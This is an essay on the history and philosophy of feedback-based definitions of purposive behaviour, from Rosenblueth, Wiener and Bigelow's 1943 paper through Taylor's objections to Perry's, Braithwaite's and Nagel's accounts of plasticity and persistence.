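# Early philosophical objections to feedback-based definitions of purposive behavior

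## The 1943 definition of purpose as error correction

Purposive behavior is behavior directed toward a goal, as when a cat stalks a mouse in order to catch it. A teleological explanation, from the Greek *telos* (end), explains an event by the end it serves. Aristotle counted such ends among the causes of things, and wrote that health is the cause of a man's walking about. Modern scientists mostly gave this up. They objected that an end lies in the future and so cannot determine what happens now, an argument von Glasersfeld (1990) presents with some sympathy in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*. But animals do seem to pursue things, and it is hard to describe what a hunting cat is doing without mentioning the mouse.

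In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, thought they could keep the concept of purpose without supposing that a goal causes the behavior that precedes it. They tied goal-seeking to negative feedback, which is control that uses the gap between the present state and a goal to reduce that gap. On their account, a target-seeking torpedo and a hunting cat are purposeful in the same sense. Taylor (1950) attacked the definition directly in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, while other philosophers tried to repair it. The argument over which systems have goals moved into the philosophy of biology and, much later, into debates about AI agents.

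The idea came out of a gunnery problem. Wiener recalls in *Cybernetics* that airplanes had become so fast, relative to the shells fired at them, that a gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be. He and Bigelow worked on a device to predict that position, and their mathematics had to account for the behavior of both the gunner and the pilot. They came to think that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary action. For example, someone who wills to pick up a pencil does not know which muscles to contract, but at each stage his movement reduces the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up.

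Pickering points out in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that steam-engine governors and household thermostats had long used negative feedback, and that the gunnery predictor was not a success. The new step in 1943 was to give a single analysis of purposeful behavior that covered machines, animals and people.

### Looking only at inputs and outputs

To analyze such different things in the same way, Rosenblueth and colleagues use a method they call behavioristic. They examine an object's output and how it relates to the input, and leave out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. The output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and the input is any outside event that modifies the object. They call the study of an object's internal makeup "functional", which can confuse modern readers because the word now often means nearly the opposite.

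A cat and a torpedo have little in common internally, as the 1943 paper acknowledges. Organisms are mostly colloids and proteins, and machines are mostly metal. The fastest nerve fibers conduct about a thousand impulses per second, while the machines of the day ran at a million cycles or more. A human eye has some 6.5 million cones working in parallel, but a television receiver scans its picture with the equivalent of one. An investigator who looks only at inputs and outputs ignores these differences. In *Organisms as Agents*, a close reading of the paper, Nahas (2025) attributes the approach's broad use to this omission, since different physical structures can produce the same behavior and a description of that behavior can therefore apply in both physiology and engineering.

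Because the method considers only the relation between input and output, and nothing inside the system, it cannot distinguish two systems that behave alike, even if only one of them really has a goal.

### From behavior to prediction

The classification begins by defining behavior broadly, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor noted that even a perfectly still object with other things moving around it would qualify. Rosenblueth and colleagues grant that the term is too broad to be useful as it stands, so they narrow it in steps.

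"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first distinguishes active from passive behavior. Behavior is active when the object itself supplies the energy in its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone's behavior is passive. A soaring bird's is also passive, though less obviously, because the bird steers using energy that stays in the moving air.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into purposeful and random. An act is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time ..." with some other object or event. The paper never defines "correlation", as Taylor observed, and he took it to mean no more than standing in some mutual relation. The definition involves both a final condition, which may be called the goal state, and an object that figures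 in that condition, the goal-object, and the two are easy to confuse. When a cat chases a mouse, the goal state is the cat having caught the mouse, and the goal-object is the mouse. During the chase the cat can see and hear the mouse, but not the state of having caught it, because that state does not exist yet.

Rosenblueth and colleagues reject as untenable the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way, and somebody designed it for a reason, but its hands do not move toward any particular final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but it can also fire at random, so reaching a target is not part of how it works. A roulette wheel is "designed precisely for purposelessness". They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", however, because the mechanism steers it toward its target.

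Von Glasersfeld objects to calling a roulette wheel purposeless, because its designers wanted random numbers and a wheel that failed to produce them would be a costly failure. This is a fair complaint about wording, but it does less damage to the distinction between purposeful and purposeless behavior. The paper already accepts, in the case of the clock, that a machine can be designed for a purpose and still perform without one. It classifies a machine by whether the machine's own movements head for a final condition, and the ball on a roulette wheel doesn't head for any particular number.

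Engineers of the time used the word "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, it meant that some of a machine's output returns as input. In an electrical amplifier, for example, the returning signal has the same sign as the original and adds to it. This is positive feedback, which does not correct errors. The paper adopts the narrow sense, in which the margin of error between an object and a goal controls what the object does. This feedback is negative because signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. The paper calls purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback "teleological".

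Some purposeful behavior is not controlled by feedback, because the target does not guide the movement once it has begun. A frog strikes at a fly, or a snake at a frog, so fast that nerve impulses from the eye probably have no time to reach the muscles and alter the strike. Someone may also set a machine that cannot detect light to run into a lamp.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" seems to contradict itself. It states that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but then recognizes a class of purposeful behavior without feedback. The two claims are consistent because they concern different times. Attaining a goal requires signals from the goal "at some time", and behavior belongs to the non-feedback class when no such signals modify it *during* the act. When a frog strikes at a fly, the sight of the fly starts and aims the strike, but the fly's later movements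 don't alter it. Nahas also reads the passage this way, with a goal-object that only triggers some purposeful acts and continuously modulates others.

This makes the two statements consistent, but only by changing what negative feedback means. A few lines before, it had meant correcting an error, and a signal that only sets off a movement does not do that. The machine that cannot sense light fits even less well, because it never receives a signal from the lamp; if anyone saw the lamp, it was the person who aimed the machine. Early readers also did not always keep the two classes apart. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch reported the paper's conclusion that "purposeful, or teleological, behavior is controlled by negative feedback", a summary that leaves out the striking frog.

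The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs toward the place where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the cat's behavior first-order prediction, since the cat has to foresee only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the path of the stone, and using a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. They argue that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information and prediction also requires information about time. They also guess that the nervous systems of rats and dogs limit them to prediction below the third or fourth order, while people may be capable of quite high orders.

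Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not think their classification of behavior followed natural divisions. Each division, they write, arbitrarily picks out one feature and leaves an "amorphous remainder", and others would have done as well, such as a division by whether output is proportional to input. They preferred theirs because it highlights purpose and prediction and applies to organisms and machines alike.

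### Correcting an error, with numbers

A heated room illustrates how negative feedback works and how it fails. The 1943 paper does not mention a thermostat; Wiener added one in his book. Suppose the room is at 12 degrees and the goal is 20. At each step, a controller measures the error, which is the goal minus the current temperature, and changes the temperature by a fixed share of that error. A household thermostat only switches the heating on and off, but using a fixed share makes the arithmetic easy.

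Suppose each correction removes half of the remaining error, a share of 0.5. The first error is 8 degrees, so the room warms by 4, to 16. The error is then 4, so the room warms by 2, to 18. The next two corrections bring it to 19 and then 19.5. Each correction is smaller than the last because the remaining error is smaller.

If the share is 2.5, the first error is again 8, but the controller heats the room by 20 degrees, to 32. The error is then minus 12, so the controller cools the room by 30 degrees, to 2. The next two temperatures are 47 and minus 20.5, and the swings keep growing.

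If each step corrects a share *k* of the error, it multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. The error shrinks toward zero when that factor is between −1 and 1, so *k* must be more than 0 and less than 2. With a share of exactly 1, the room reaches its target in one step. With 1.5, it overshoots but still settles, going 12, 24, 18, 21, 19.5. With 2, it alternates between 12 and 28 forever.

At 2.5, every correction is in the right direction: the controller heats a cold room and cools a hot one. But it acts on one reading for a whole step, and by the time it takes another, the room has gone far past 20. If it could read the temperature continuously and respond at once, the heating would fade as the room neared 20, and even a very strong heater would not overshoot. The overshoot therefore comes from the combination of strength and delay.

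Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots it. The light then stimulates the machine more strongly from the other side, so it swings back too far, and after a series of growing oscillations it misses. They compare this with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, a part at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

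Wiener and Bigelow had arrived at this comparison through engineering. Wiener recounts that they knew too much feedback makes a ship's rudder swing wildly, and asked Rosenblueth whether there was any illness in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener took this as a significant confirmation, and the 1943 paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms of purposeful movement.

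Eighty years later that guess looks partly right. *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* (Zimmet, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which patients and healthy people of the same age followed an unpredictable moving dot by bending the elbow. The patients corrected as strongly as the others but lagged further behind. The best-fitting model for healthy people included an internal predictor, which estimates where the arm is before slow sensory feedback arrives. The best-fitting model for the patients did not. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 patients and 18 controls on freer reaching movements in virtual reality. The patients' feedback had the same structure as the controls', but with a longer delay (144 versus 123 milliseconds) and a weaker correction (a gain of 1.0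 versus 1.3). In simulations of the patients, raising the correction to the normal level made tracking slightly worse.

The share of the error that the patient corrects is, if anything, rather small, perhaps to compensate for delayed feedback. This does not fit well with Wiener's phrase "excessive feedback", but it does fit his broader account of a correcting loop that has become unstable. Feedback succeeds as an account of how movements work, but measurements of tremor cannot settle whether correcting an error is the same as having a purpose.

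### Purpose without a cause in the future

The room example also shows why the definition needs no backward causation. At 12 degrees, the heating comes on because, at that moment, the thermometer reads 12 and the dial is set to 20. The room's later warmth plays no part. If the fuel runs out and the room never reaches 20, the heating will still have come on for the same reason.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited mainly because people had defined it to include a cause that comes after its effect. When scientists rightly rejected such causes, they also rejected the study of purpose. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" therefore keeps the word but narrows it to behavior controlled by the difference between the present state and the final state. Such behavior can be fully deterministic, since teleology, they write, "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology".

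"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also declares purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". This is odd, since the mechanism it describes is interesting because errors cause corrections. Nahas considers several readings and thinks the likeliest is that the paper assigns causes to the study of a thing's internal workings and purposes to the study of its outward behavior. On that reading, an engineer can learn from the torpedo's wiring why the rudder moved, an observer can learn from its track through the water what it was pursuing, and the two explanations do not compete. This position is coherent, but it depends heavily on what an observer can infer from the track.

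### Three phrases that invited trouble

The phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 definition of purposeful behavior leaves open who does the interpreting and on what grounds. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that the definition is relatively vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because it is useful. They argue that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. A person who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain produces movements without the purpose, and they suggest this is why such experiments had explained so little about voluntary acts.

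The observation is good, but it conflicts with the method, because a behavioristic study leaves out inner facts such as the awareness of voluntary activity and the physiology of the cortex. Adding feedback to the definition does not remove the vagueness of the broader class. Under the strict definition of teleological behavior, error is measured from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so a list of temperatures contains no errors until somebody has decided what the goal is.

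"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes purposive behavior as guided by signals from the goal, but it uses "goal" for both the object sought and the state to be reached. This ambiguity is easy to miss when a torpedo homes on a ship, because the ship gives off signals that the torpedo can detect. The goal state, however, is the torpedo's having hit the ship, and a state that has not come about sends no signals. The problem is clearer with a thermostat set to 20 degrees. The thermometer measures the room's current temperature, and the target comes from the dial, not from anything in the room. Von Glasersfeld places the goal inside the mechanism, as a reference value with which it compares what it senses, and credits this idea to the 1943 paper. Perhaps the paper should have said this, but it says that signals come from the goal, which causes difficulties when an animal searches for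 something that is not there.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because seeking a target is part of how it performs. If a ship changes course after the shot, the torpedo turns to follow it, while a gun does nothing in response. Philosophers had long used "intrinsic" differently, for the purposes a thing has of its own accord. In this older usage, a growing plant or a feeding animal seems to act on its own behalf, while a knife has only an extrinsic purpose, which its maker or user gives it. Nahas traces the contrast to Aristotle and Kant. By that standard the torpedo's purpose is also extrinsic, since the people who built and fired it chose what it should hit.

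That is a real difference between two machines, but it leaves open whose goal the torpedo is pursuing. The behavioristic method seems unable to answer that question, because the torpedo's track looks the same whoever the goal belongs to. Nahas concludes that the method cannot draw the old distinction. A defender of the paper can reply that science never needed the distinction, but for a critic like Taylor, who thought the definition counted mere mechanisms as purposive, that reply conceded the point in dispute.

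## Taylor's charge that the definition admits mere mechanisms

Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) won many readers for ideas that he, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had published five years earlier. Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, examined their paper closely in his "Comments" of 1950 because he thought it had taken on an importance that was not fully apparent at first. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume of *Philosophy of Science* with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). Taylor then wrote a rejoinder in which he explained what he took purpose to be.

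Taylor's case against the definition has three premises. First, the terms "behavior", "correlation" and "final condition" are so broad that almost any object satisfies them. Second, adding negative feedback does not narrow them enough. Third, nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly referring to people's purposes. If these premises are true, a torpedo has a goal only in the sense that a hammer does, because somebody wants something done with it.

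### Terms that fit almost anything

Taylor went through the definition word by word. He said that "behavior" covered even a perfectly still object and that "correlation" seemed to mean any mutual relation. He added that the paper's argument would not change if "correlation" had a stricter sense, in which things vary together in a constant way, as the hands of a clock do.

The term "final condition" is just as loose. In *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the cybernetic concept of an "internal goal", Rózsahegyi (1969) imagines a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a final condition and stand in a definite spatial relation to everything else in the room, but nobody supposes that the clock was heading there. Rosenblueth and colleagues had excluded clocks because there is no specific final condition toward which a clock's movement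 "strives". The stopped clock has a final condition but did not strive toward it, and striving is what the definition was meant to explain. Rózsahegyi has a better reason for excluding the clock, because he argues that its stopping at eleven does not help explain how it ran before.

Taylor is right that the definition's terms, taken individually, are broad enough to admit mere mechanisms. This doesn't establish his charge by itself, because the 1943 paper narrows the definition with later restrictions. He also needs his second premise, that those restrictions fail.

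### A motorboat, a rope and a water tank

In a note, Taylor paraphrases negative feedback as control in which the effects of an object's behavior act back on it "to oppose whatever it is doing". He takes this to be the same idea as in the 1943 paper, but his paraphrase leaves out the goal and therefore the error, which is defined relative to the goal.

A motorboat with a fixed throttle fits Taylor's paraphrase of negative feedback but not the 1943 wording. The boat burns its own fuel, so its behavior is active. Drag increases with speed until it balances the propeller's thrust, and the boat settles at, say, 12 knots. If a gust slows it, the drag falls and the boat speeds up to 12 again. The effects of its motion thus oppose its motion, which is all the paraphrase requires. The 1943 wording requires a margin of error to control the engine, but nothing on board measures how far the speed is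 from 12, and the throttle stays where it was.

The 1943 method does not let an investigator look inside the boat to check for a speed regulator. A record of the boat's speeds shows only a disturbance and a recovery, and it would look much the same with a regulator as without one. Taylor's paraphrase misstates the definition, but it fairly describes the evidence an outside observer would have in a case like this.

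*Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) recounts another of Taylor's examples, in which a ship pulls a torpedo by a rope attached to the torpedo's nose. The rope corrects any deviation, and the torpedo eventually hits the ship. Taylor argued that this torpedo would also qualify as a teleological machine. As it stands, the example fails because the ship supplies the energy and the torpedo's behavior is as passive as a thrown stone's.

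But the example is easy to repair. If the torpedo had a motor and a winch, it could reel itself in along the rope, supplying its own energy, recovering when a wave knocked it sideways, and following the ship around a turn. Rosenblueth and colleagues could still exclude it by denying that the pull of the rope is a signal from the goal, but they never explain what a signal is.

The requirement that behavior be active also makes purpose depend on where a device gets its energy, which is hard to believe. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, uses the flush toilet as its first example. When the water in the tank drops, a float opens a valve, and as the tank refills, the float rises and closes it. If pressure in the mains pushes the water in, the energy comes from outside, so the behavior is passive under the 1943 paper's definition. If the tank has its own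 pump, the behavior is active, and the same float and valve make it teleological.

Other examples of Taylor's would not have troubled Rosenblueth and Wiener. In *Teleology*, a 2024 book on goals and functions in nature, Tugby quotes Taylor's description of a thermostat, which "controls, and is in turn controlled by, temperature", and notes that he also discussed a pendulum. Rosenblueth and Wiener readily counted the thermostat as purposive. It is a counterexample only for someone who already believes that thermostats have no purposes, and Tugby doubts that examples resting on such intuitions can support firm conclusions.

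### Borrowed purposes

Taylor's third premise depends less on intuitions about particular machines. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without referring to human purposes. A torpedo that sinks a ship also burns up its fuel, makes a loud noise and destroys itself. If people's wishes do not matter, it is unclear why hitting the ship is the goal rather than one of these other results. In his rejoinder, Taylor referred to the philosopher C. A. Mace, who had argued in 1935 that one could plausibly select any actual result as the end of such a process.

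The 1943 wording leaves room for Taylor's charge because it defines error relative to the state "interpreted as the purpose", and people would naturally interpret a torpedo's purpose from what navies want. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that human wishes are irrelevant. Tugby reports their good example of a weapon that might pursue victims its designer never intended, and keep pursuing them as circumstances change. Someone trying to escape it would be better off watching what it follows than considering what its designer intended.

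The water tank also shows that the goal an observer infers from a machine's behavior need not be a copy of a human goal. Most tanks have a line marking the best level for flushing. If somebody bends the float arm, the valve may close an inch below the line, and the mechanism will restore that lower level after every flush. An observer can discover the level the tank maintains without knowing which level the owner wants.

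Rózsahegyi takes a position between the two sides. A hunting gun serves a human purpose just as a torpedo does, so human purposes cannot distinguish them. The gun works the same way whether or not an animal is in front of it, while the appearance of a target changes the torpedo's whole operation. To that extent, Rosenblueth and Wiener are right to look at the machine. But Rózsahegyi holds that nobody can explain *what* a machine's goal is without mentioning people, because the final state first existed as an idea in the designer's head.

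The last step confuses where a goal came from with what the goal is. The designer's idea explains why the tank exists and why it has a float, but not why the water now stops an inch below the line. Still, this reply to Taylor only partly succeeds. The tank's behavior shows that the mechanism maintains a certain water level, but not that the mechanism is for maintaining that level rather than for closing the valve, which always accompanies it. Taylor could say that deciding between the two requires referring to people's purposes again.

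### The car without a driver

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied sharply, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. According to Malapi-Nelson, they treated several of his points as merely verbal and accused him of relying on a Newtonian "philosopher's physics" that could not adequately describe how causes work in complex systems. That accusation does little to help them, because a thermostat is a simple device that Newton could easily have understood.

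*The Engineering of Purpose* opens by quoting their best argument, a thought experiment in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. In either case, the man sees the car turn when he turns and speed up when he runs. He can predict both cars in the same way and has the same reasons to climb a wall. If the movements of the human-driven car justify calling its behavior purposeful, so do those of the mechanically guided car.

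However, Rosenblueth and Wiener's description assumes from the outset that the car follows the man "with the clear purpose of running him down". That is common sense when the car has a driver, but they have to prove it for the car without one. The comparison works only if the first car's purpose lies in how it moves. They say as much elsewhere in the reply, where, as Rózsahegyi cites it, they hold that one must recognize purpose from the nature of the act, not by studying the structure of the acting object or speculating about it.

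An observer can do more than glance at the car once. Tugby credits the reply with the idea that an investigator can test for a goal. The investigator guesses what a system's goal is, puts the system in new situations and sees whether its behavior changes as expected. In one of the reply's examples, a machine responds to light, and its goal may be either to seek the light or to avoid it. Moving a lamp around will show which.

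Experiments can also distinguish some cases that look the same in a simple record. If the motorboat with the fixed throttle has to tow a barge, it will settle at a lower speed and stay there, whereas a boat with a regulator will open its throttle and recover most of the lost speed. Rosenblueth and Wiener thus have more evidence to draw on than Taylor's criticisms suggest, because an observer can interfere with a system as well as watch it.

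They also seem to have accepted that some very simple things would meet the definition. Tugby notes that their examples include a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943 they had used an ordinary roulette wheel as their model of purposelessness, but a weighted one favors a particular result, and a compass needle swings back toward north when someone turns it aside.

The compass does not fit the original scheme, which applied the term "purposeful" only to active behavior. The needle's behavior is passive because the energy for its return comes from the push that displaced it. Perhaps Rosenblueth and Wiener had dropped that restriction. Taylor notes in his rejoinder that they used the phrase "teleological purpose" for what certain active objects exhibit, which suggests a wide class of purposeful things with a narrower class inside it that includes the torpedo. If so, admitting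 the compass leaves the narrower class unchanged but makes the word "purposeful" much less informative.

Rosenblueth and Wiener softened their position by treating purpose as a matter of degree. A compass can recover from a nudge, a torpedo can adjust to currents, waves and a ship that changes course, and a cat can deal with far more. On this view, there is no need to find the exact point at which purpose begins, just as physicists don't need to set a temperature at which things become hot.

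It is unclear what the scale measures. A good missile finds its target more reliably than a one-year-old gets a spoon to her mouth, but it is strange to conclude that the missile has more purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that the child copes with a greater variety of obstacles. She will look for the spoon if it falls and complain if someone takes it. This would put the child above the missile, but a critic can still say that the scale then measures versatility, which purposeful creatures tend to have but some machines have too.

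### Taylor's account in terms of belief and desire

In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted Rosenblueth and Wiener's complaint that he had never said what he meant by purpose, but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. He returned to their example of a car, supposing that it follows a pedestrian, gets closer and closer, and perhaps hits him. As Rózsahegyi summarizes the passage, the driver may have wanted to run the man down or only to frighten him, or the brakes may have failed, in which case hitting him was not purposeful. The car's behavior does not reveal which of these explanations is true. Taylor concluded that purpose requires that a desire and a belief about some future state precede the behavior.

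The belief does not have to be conscious. Taylor writes that a man whose chair collapses under him may be said to have believed that it would hold him, even though he had not thought about the chair, and that something similar is true of desires. Taylor said that his analysis was suggested by Ducasse's article *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. In it, Ducasse defended teleological explanation in psychology but complained that a recent defender had distinguished it from mechanism much too loosely.

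More tests would distinguish the three drivers. One whose brakes have failed will steer away from the man if he can. One who wants to frighten the man will keep stopping short, unlike one who wants to kill him. Taylor's example shows that a single episode does not establish the driver's purpose, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he draws.

But Taylor can accept every one of these tests as evidence of a purpose and still deny that they define what a purpose is. A doctor recognizes measles by the rash, but the rash is not the disease. Taylor also notes that an agent does not have to infer his own purpose by observing his behavior. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that purpose consists in behavior, and especially for Rosenblueth and Wiener, because the 1943 paper based the concept of purpose on the awareness of "voluntary activity".

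Whether Taylor answered them or changed the subject depends on which of their claims is meant. Rózsahegyi thinks that Taylor was obviously right about conscious human action but used this against the cybernetic concept without examining what the concept was for. This criticism has some merit. An engineer who wants to know what a homing torpedo and a reaching arm have in common learns nothing from being told that the torpedo has no desires. If "purposeful" is a technical term for systems that correct errors, Taylor's analysis concerns a different concept.

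Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted more than a technical term, however. They claimed that a man, a cat and a torpedo are purposeful in the same sense, and their argument for this started from the example of a man who decides to drink a glass of water. On Taylor's account, the man is purposeful because of what he wants and believes, and the torpedo resembles him only in its movements. If this account is correct, it refutes their claim.

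The chair example is a weak point in Taylor's account. If a man can be said to have a belief about his chair merely because he sits down without checking it, it is unclear why a torpedo can't be said to believe that there is a ship to port merely because it turns that way. Taylor needs to say what the man has and the torpedo lacks, and he can't simply answer "a belief". To count most human action as purposeful, he must loosen the notion of belief to cover habits and unnoticed assumptions, but the more he loosens it, the closer it comes to the kind of state a machine could be in.

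Explaining purpose by desire may also be circular, since a desire is already directed at an end. Tugby raises this problem for later theories that give machines inner representations of their goals, because the idea of a state that is *about* something may itself be teleological and so unable to explain teleology in simpler terms. Taylor could accept this if he only wanted to say which things have purposes, but it would leave unexplained how a purely physical thing comes to have one.

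### Perry's thermostat of 1917

Taylor also pointed out that the thesis was not new. In a 1914 paper, Stevenson Smith had described many cases of self-regulating behavior as "auto-adjustment" without connecting them to purpose. Taylor wrote that Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis more than thirty years before the exchange, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples.

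Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, calls the process "complementary adjustment" and writes it as E + R = C, where E is the environment's action, R is the system's response and C is a constant result. In the simplest form, E and R cancel. If an open window takes three degrees from a room and the furnace puts three back, the change is zero. Perry insists that the system must do something to offset the disturbance. He therefore excludes a candle flame, which regains its shape after a gust only because the gust has stopped.

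Perry extends the idea to hunger, healing and growth, and to behavior that starts before the disturbance arrives, as when a bird flies south in autumn. An animal's pursuit of its prey is another example, since the early part of the chase makes sense only as preparation for the catch. Perry had therefore already dealt with much of the behavior that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow later described in terms of feedback and prediction.

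Perry only partly helps Taylor's case, because he rejects the argument from borrowed purposes. He writes that it is "accidental", as far as the mechanism itself is concerned, that human beings designed and built the thermostat, and that such a thing might have originated in the course of nature. He also thinks it is not nonsense to call the temperature on the dial good and a cold wind bad.

Perry still prefers to keep the language of purpose for adjustment that can be modified. In complementary adjustment, he argues, the response occurs because of the stimulus. The furnace starts because the room has cooled, and it would start even if someone had disconnected the radiators and no warmth could follow. For the response to occur because of its result, the system would have to act when acting leads to that result, and not otherwise. Perry thinks that automatic adjustment does not meet this condition.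 Under his provisional definition, which is fairly close to Taylor's, an action is purposive when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it.

Perry's objection is more useful than the complaint that a thermostat is a mere mechanism, because it identifies something a thermostat cannot do. But requiring that ability may exclude thermostats without excluding other machines. In a book first published in 1952, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby described a system with two feedback loops, which Rózsahegyi explains with Ashby's example of a cat and a fire. A cat that has never met a fire may walk up to it. If the cat gets burned, the harm upsets its internal balance, and its response to flames changes until it finds one that keeps the balance steady. Ashby thought a machine could learn in the same way. Such a machine would drop a response that led to the wrong result, which is at least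 close to what Perry asked for.

Defenders of the 1943 definition can therefore accept that the thermostat, and apparently the compass, are purposeful in a small way, and give up the idea that purpose sets a thing apart from ordinary machinery. Anyone who rejects this has to say what these mechanisms lack. Rosenblueth and colleagues had anticipated the demand when they wrote that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had appeared so far. If the missing feature is a pattern of behavior, an engineer can try to build it. If it is belief or desire, the critic has to explain what makes a state a belief without counting the torpedo's turn to port as a belief.

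## Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel on plastic and persistent behavior

Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel agreed with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 paper that purpose is a pattern of behavior, but described a different pattern. In the 1943 paper, signals from a goal guide the act. R. B. Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, asked instead whether the system would reach the same outcome under many different conditions. He proposed this test in an address to the Aristotelian Society in 1946–47 and developed it in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), developed their own versions. Nagel later called this kind of theory the system-property view, because it defines goal-directedness by how a system is currently organized and behaves.

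Biologists already knew this pattern well. In 1945 the biologist E. S. Russell listed its features, and the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reproduces his list. Action normally stops when an animal reaches its goal and continues if it does not. The animal may switch to another method, or use one method more when another falls short. It can reach the same goal from different starting points, and the end varies less than the method. Russell's list cannot explain what a goal is, because it uses the word "goal" throughout, though it describes a hungry animal well. The philosophers wanted to keep his observations without using the word.

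### Plasticity and persistence

Nagel distinguished two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if it stays on course by compensating for disturbances within a certain range. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated, so a breeze too light to prevent it does not count.

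Tugby's example is a falcon hunting in a grassy field. Its behavior is plastic because it will make its way toward nearby prey from wherever in the field it starts, and persistent because it changes its flight if the prey moves or something blocks the way.

The frog in the 1943 paper can hit flies to its left or right, near or far, so its strike is plastic with respect to catching flies. But the frog cannot correct a strike in progress, so the strike is not persistent.

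A system that is persistent without being plastic is harder to find. A system that compensates for a disturbance reaches its outcome by a path it would not otherwise have taken, and reaching an outcome by different paths is one of the two ways to be plastic. Persistence therefore requires some plasticity and is the more demanding property.

Writers distinguish plasticity from persistence in different ways. Braithwaite described plasticity itself as "persistence towards the goal under varying conditions". Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, explains the distinction in terms of forces that deflect a system from a state and forces that restore it. On his account, behavior is plastic if the restoring forces can vary in strength and direction, and persistent if, within limits, they eventually balance the deflecting forces. He adds that a system may swing around its goal state instead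 of staying exactly at it, or may approach it ever more closely, as the heated room did when each correction removed half the remaining error.

### Braithwaite's causal chains

Braithwaite treated a piece of behavior as a causal chain, in which the state of the system and its surroundings at each moment determines what happens next. The field conditions *f* are everything in the surroundings that affects the behavior while the chain lasts. For a given system *b* and initial state *e*, each set of field conditions *f* determines exactly one chain *c*.

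For a given type of event Γ (gamma), a chain is "Γ-goal-attaining" if it ends in an event of type Γ and contains no other event of that type. Braithwaite called the class of field conditions that produce such chains the system's "variancy". The behavior is plastic toward Γ if this class has more than one member.

Suppose a hungry rat stands at the entrance to a maze with food at the far end, and Γ is the rat's eating the food. If the left corridor is open, the rat runs left and eats. If only the right one is open, it runs right and eats. If the experimenter floods the floor, it swims and eats. If both corridors are blocked, it does not eat. The variancy contains the first three conditions but not the last, so the rat's behavior is plastic toward eating.

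No cause in these chains comes after its effect, and Γ is only a label for a type of event. The definition also explains why people find it useful to talk about goals. Someone who knows that rats get to the food under most conditions likely to arise can predict that this rat will eat, without knowing which corridor is open.

The definition also does not require a feedback device. In *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, a critical study of three such theories, Wright notes that Braithwaite therefore does not have to find a goal-object that sends out signals. But Wright also finds several difficulties, some of which arise because the goal must come last in the chain. When a driver skids off a wet road, the chain might end when the last hubcap stops rolling, when the driver recovers in the hospital, or later still. A goal can also come in the middle of a chain, as lunch does during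 a trip to the zoo. Braithwaite could deal with both cases by ending the chain at the first event of type Γ, but he would then have to choose the type carefully, because an animal looking for a shady place to rest may walk through other patches of shade on the way.

Wright's example of a lump of clay is more damaging. The clay, dropped from a given place, hits the same spot on the floor whether the air is still or suitable currents push it from opposite sides. The outcome is the same under two sets of field conditions, which is all Braithwaite requires.

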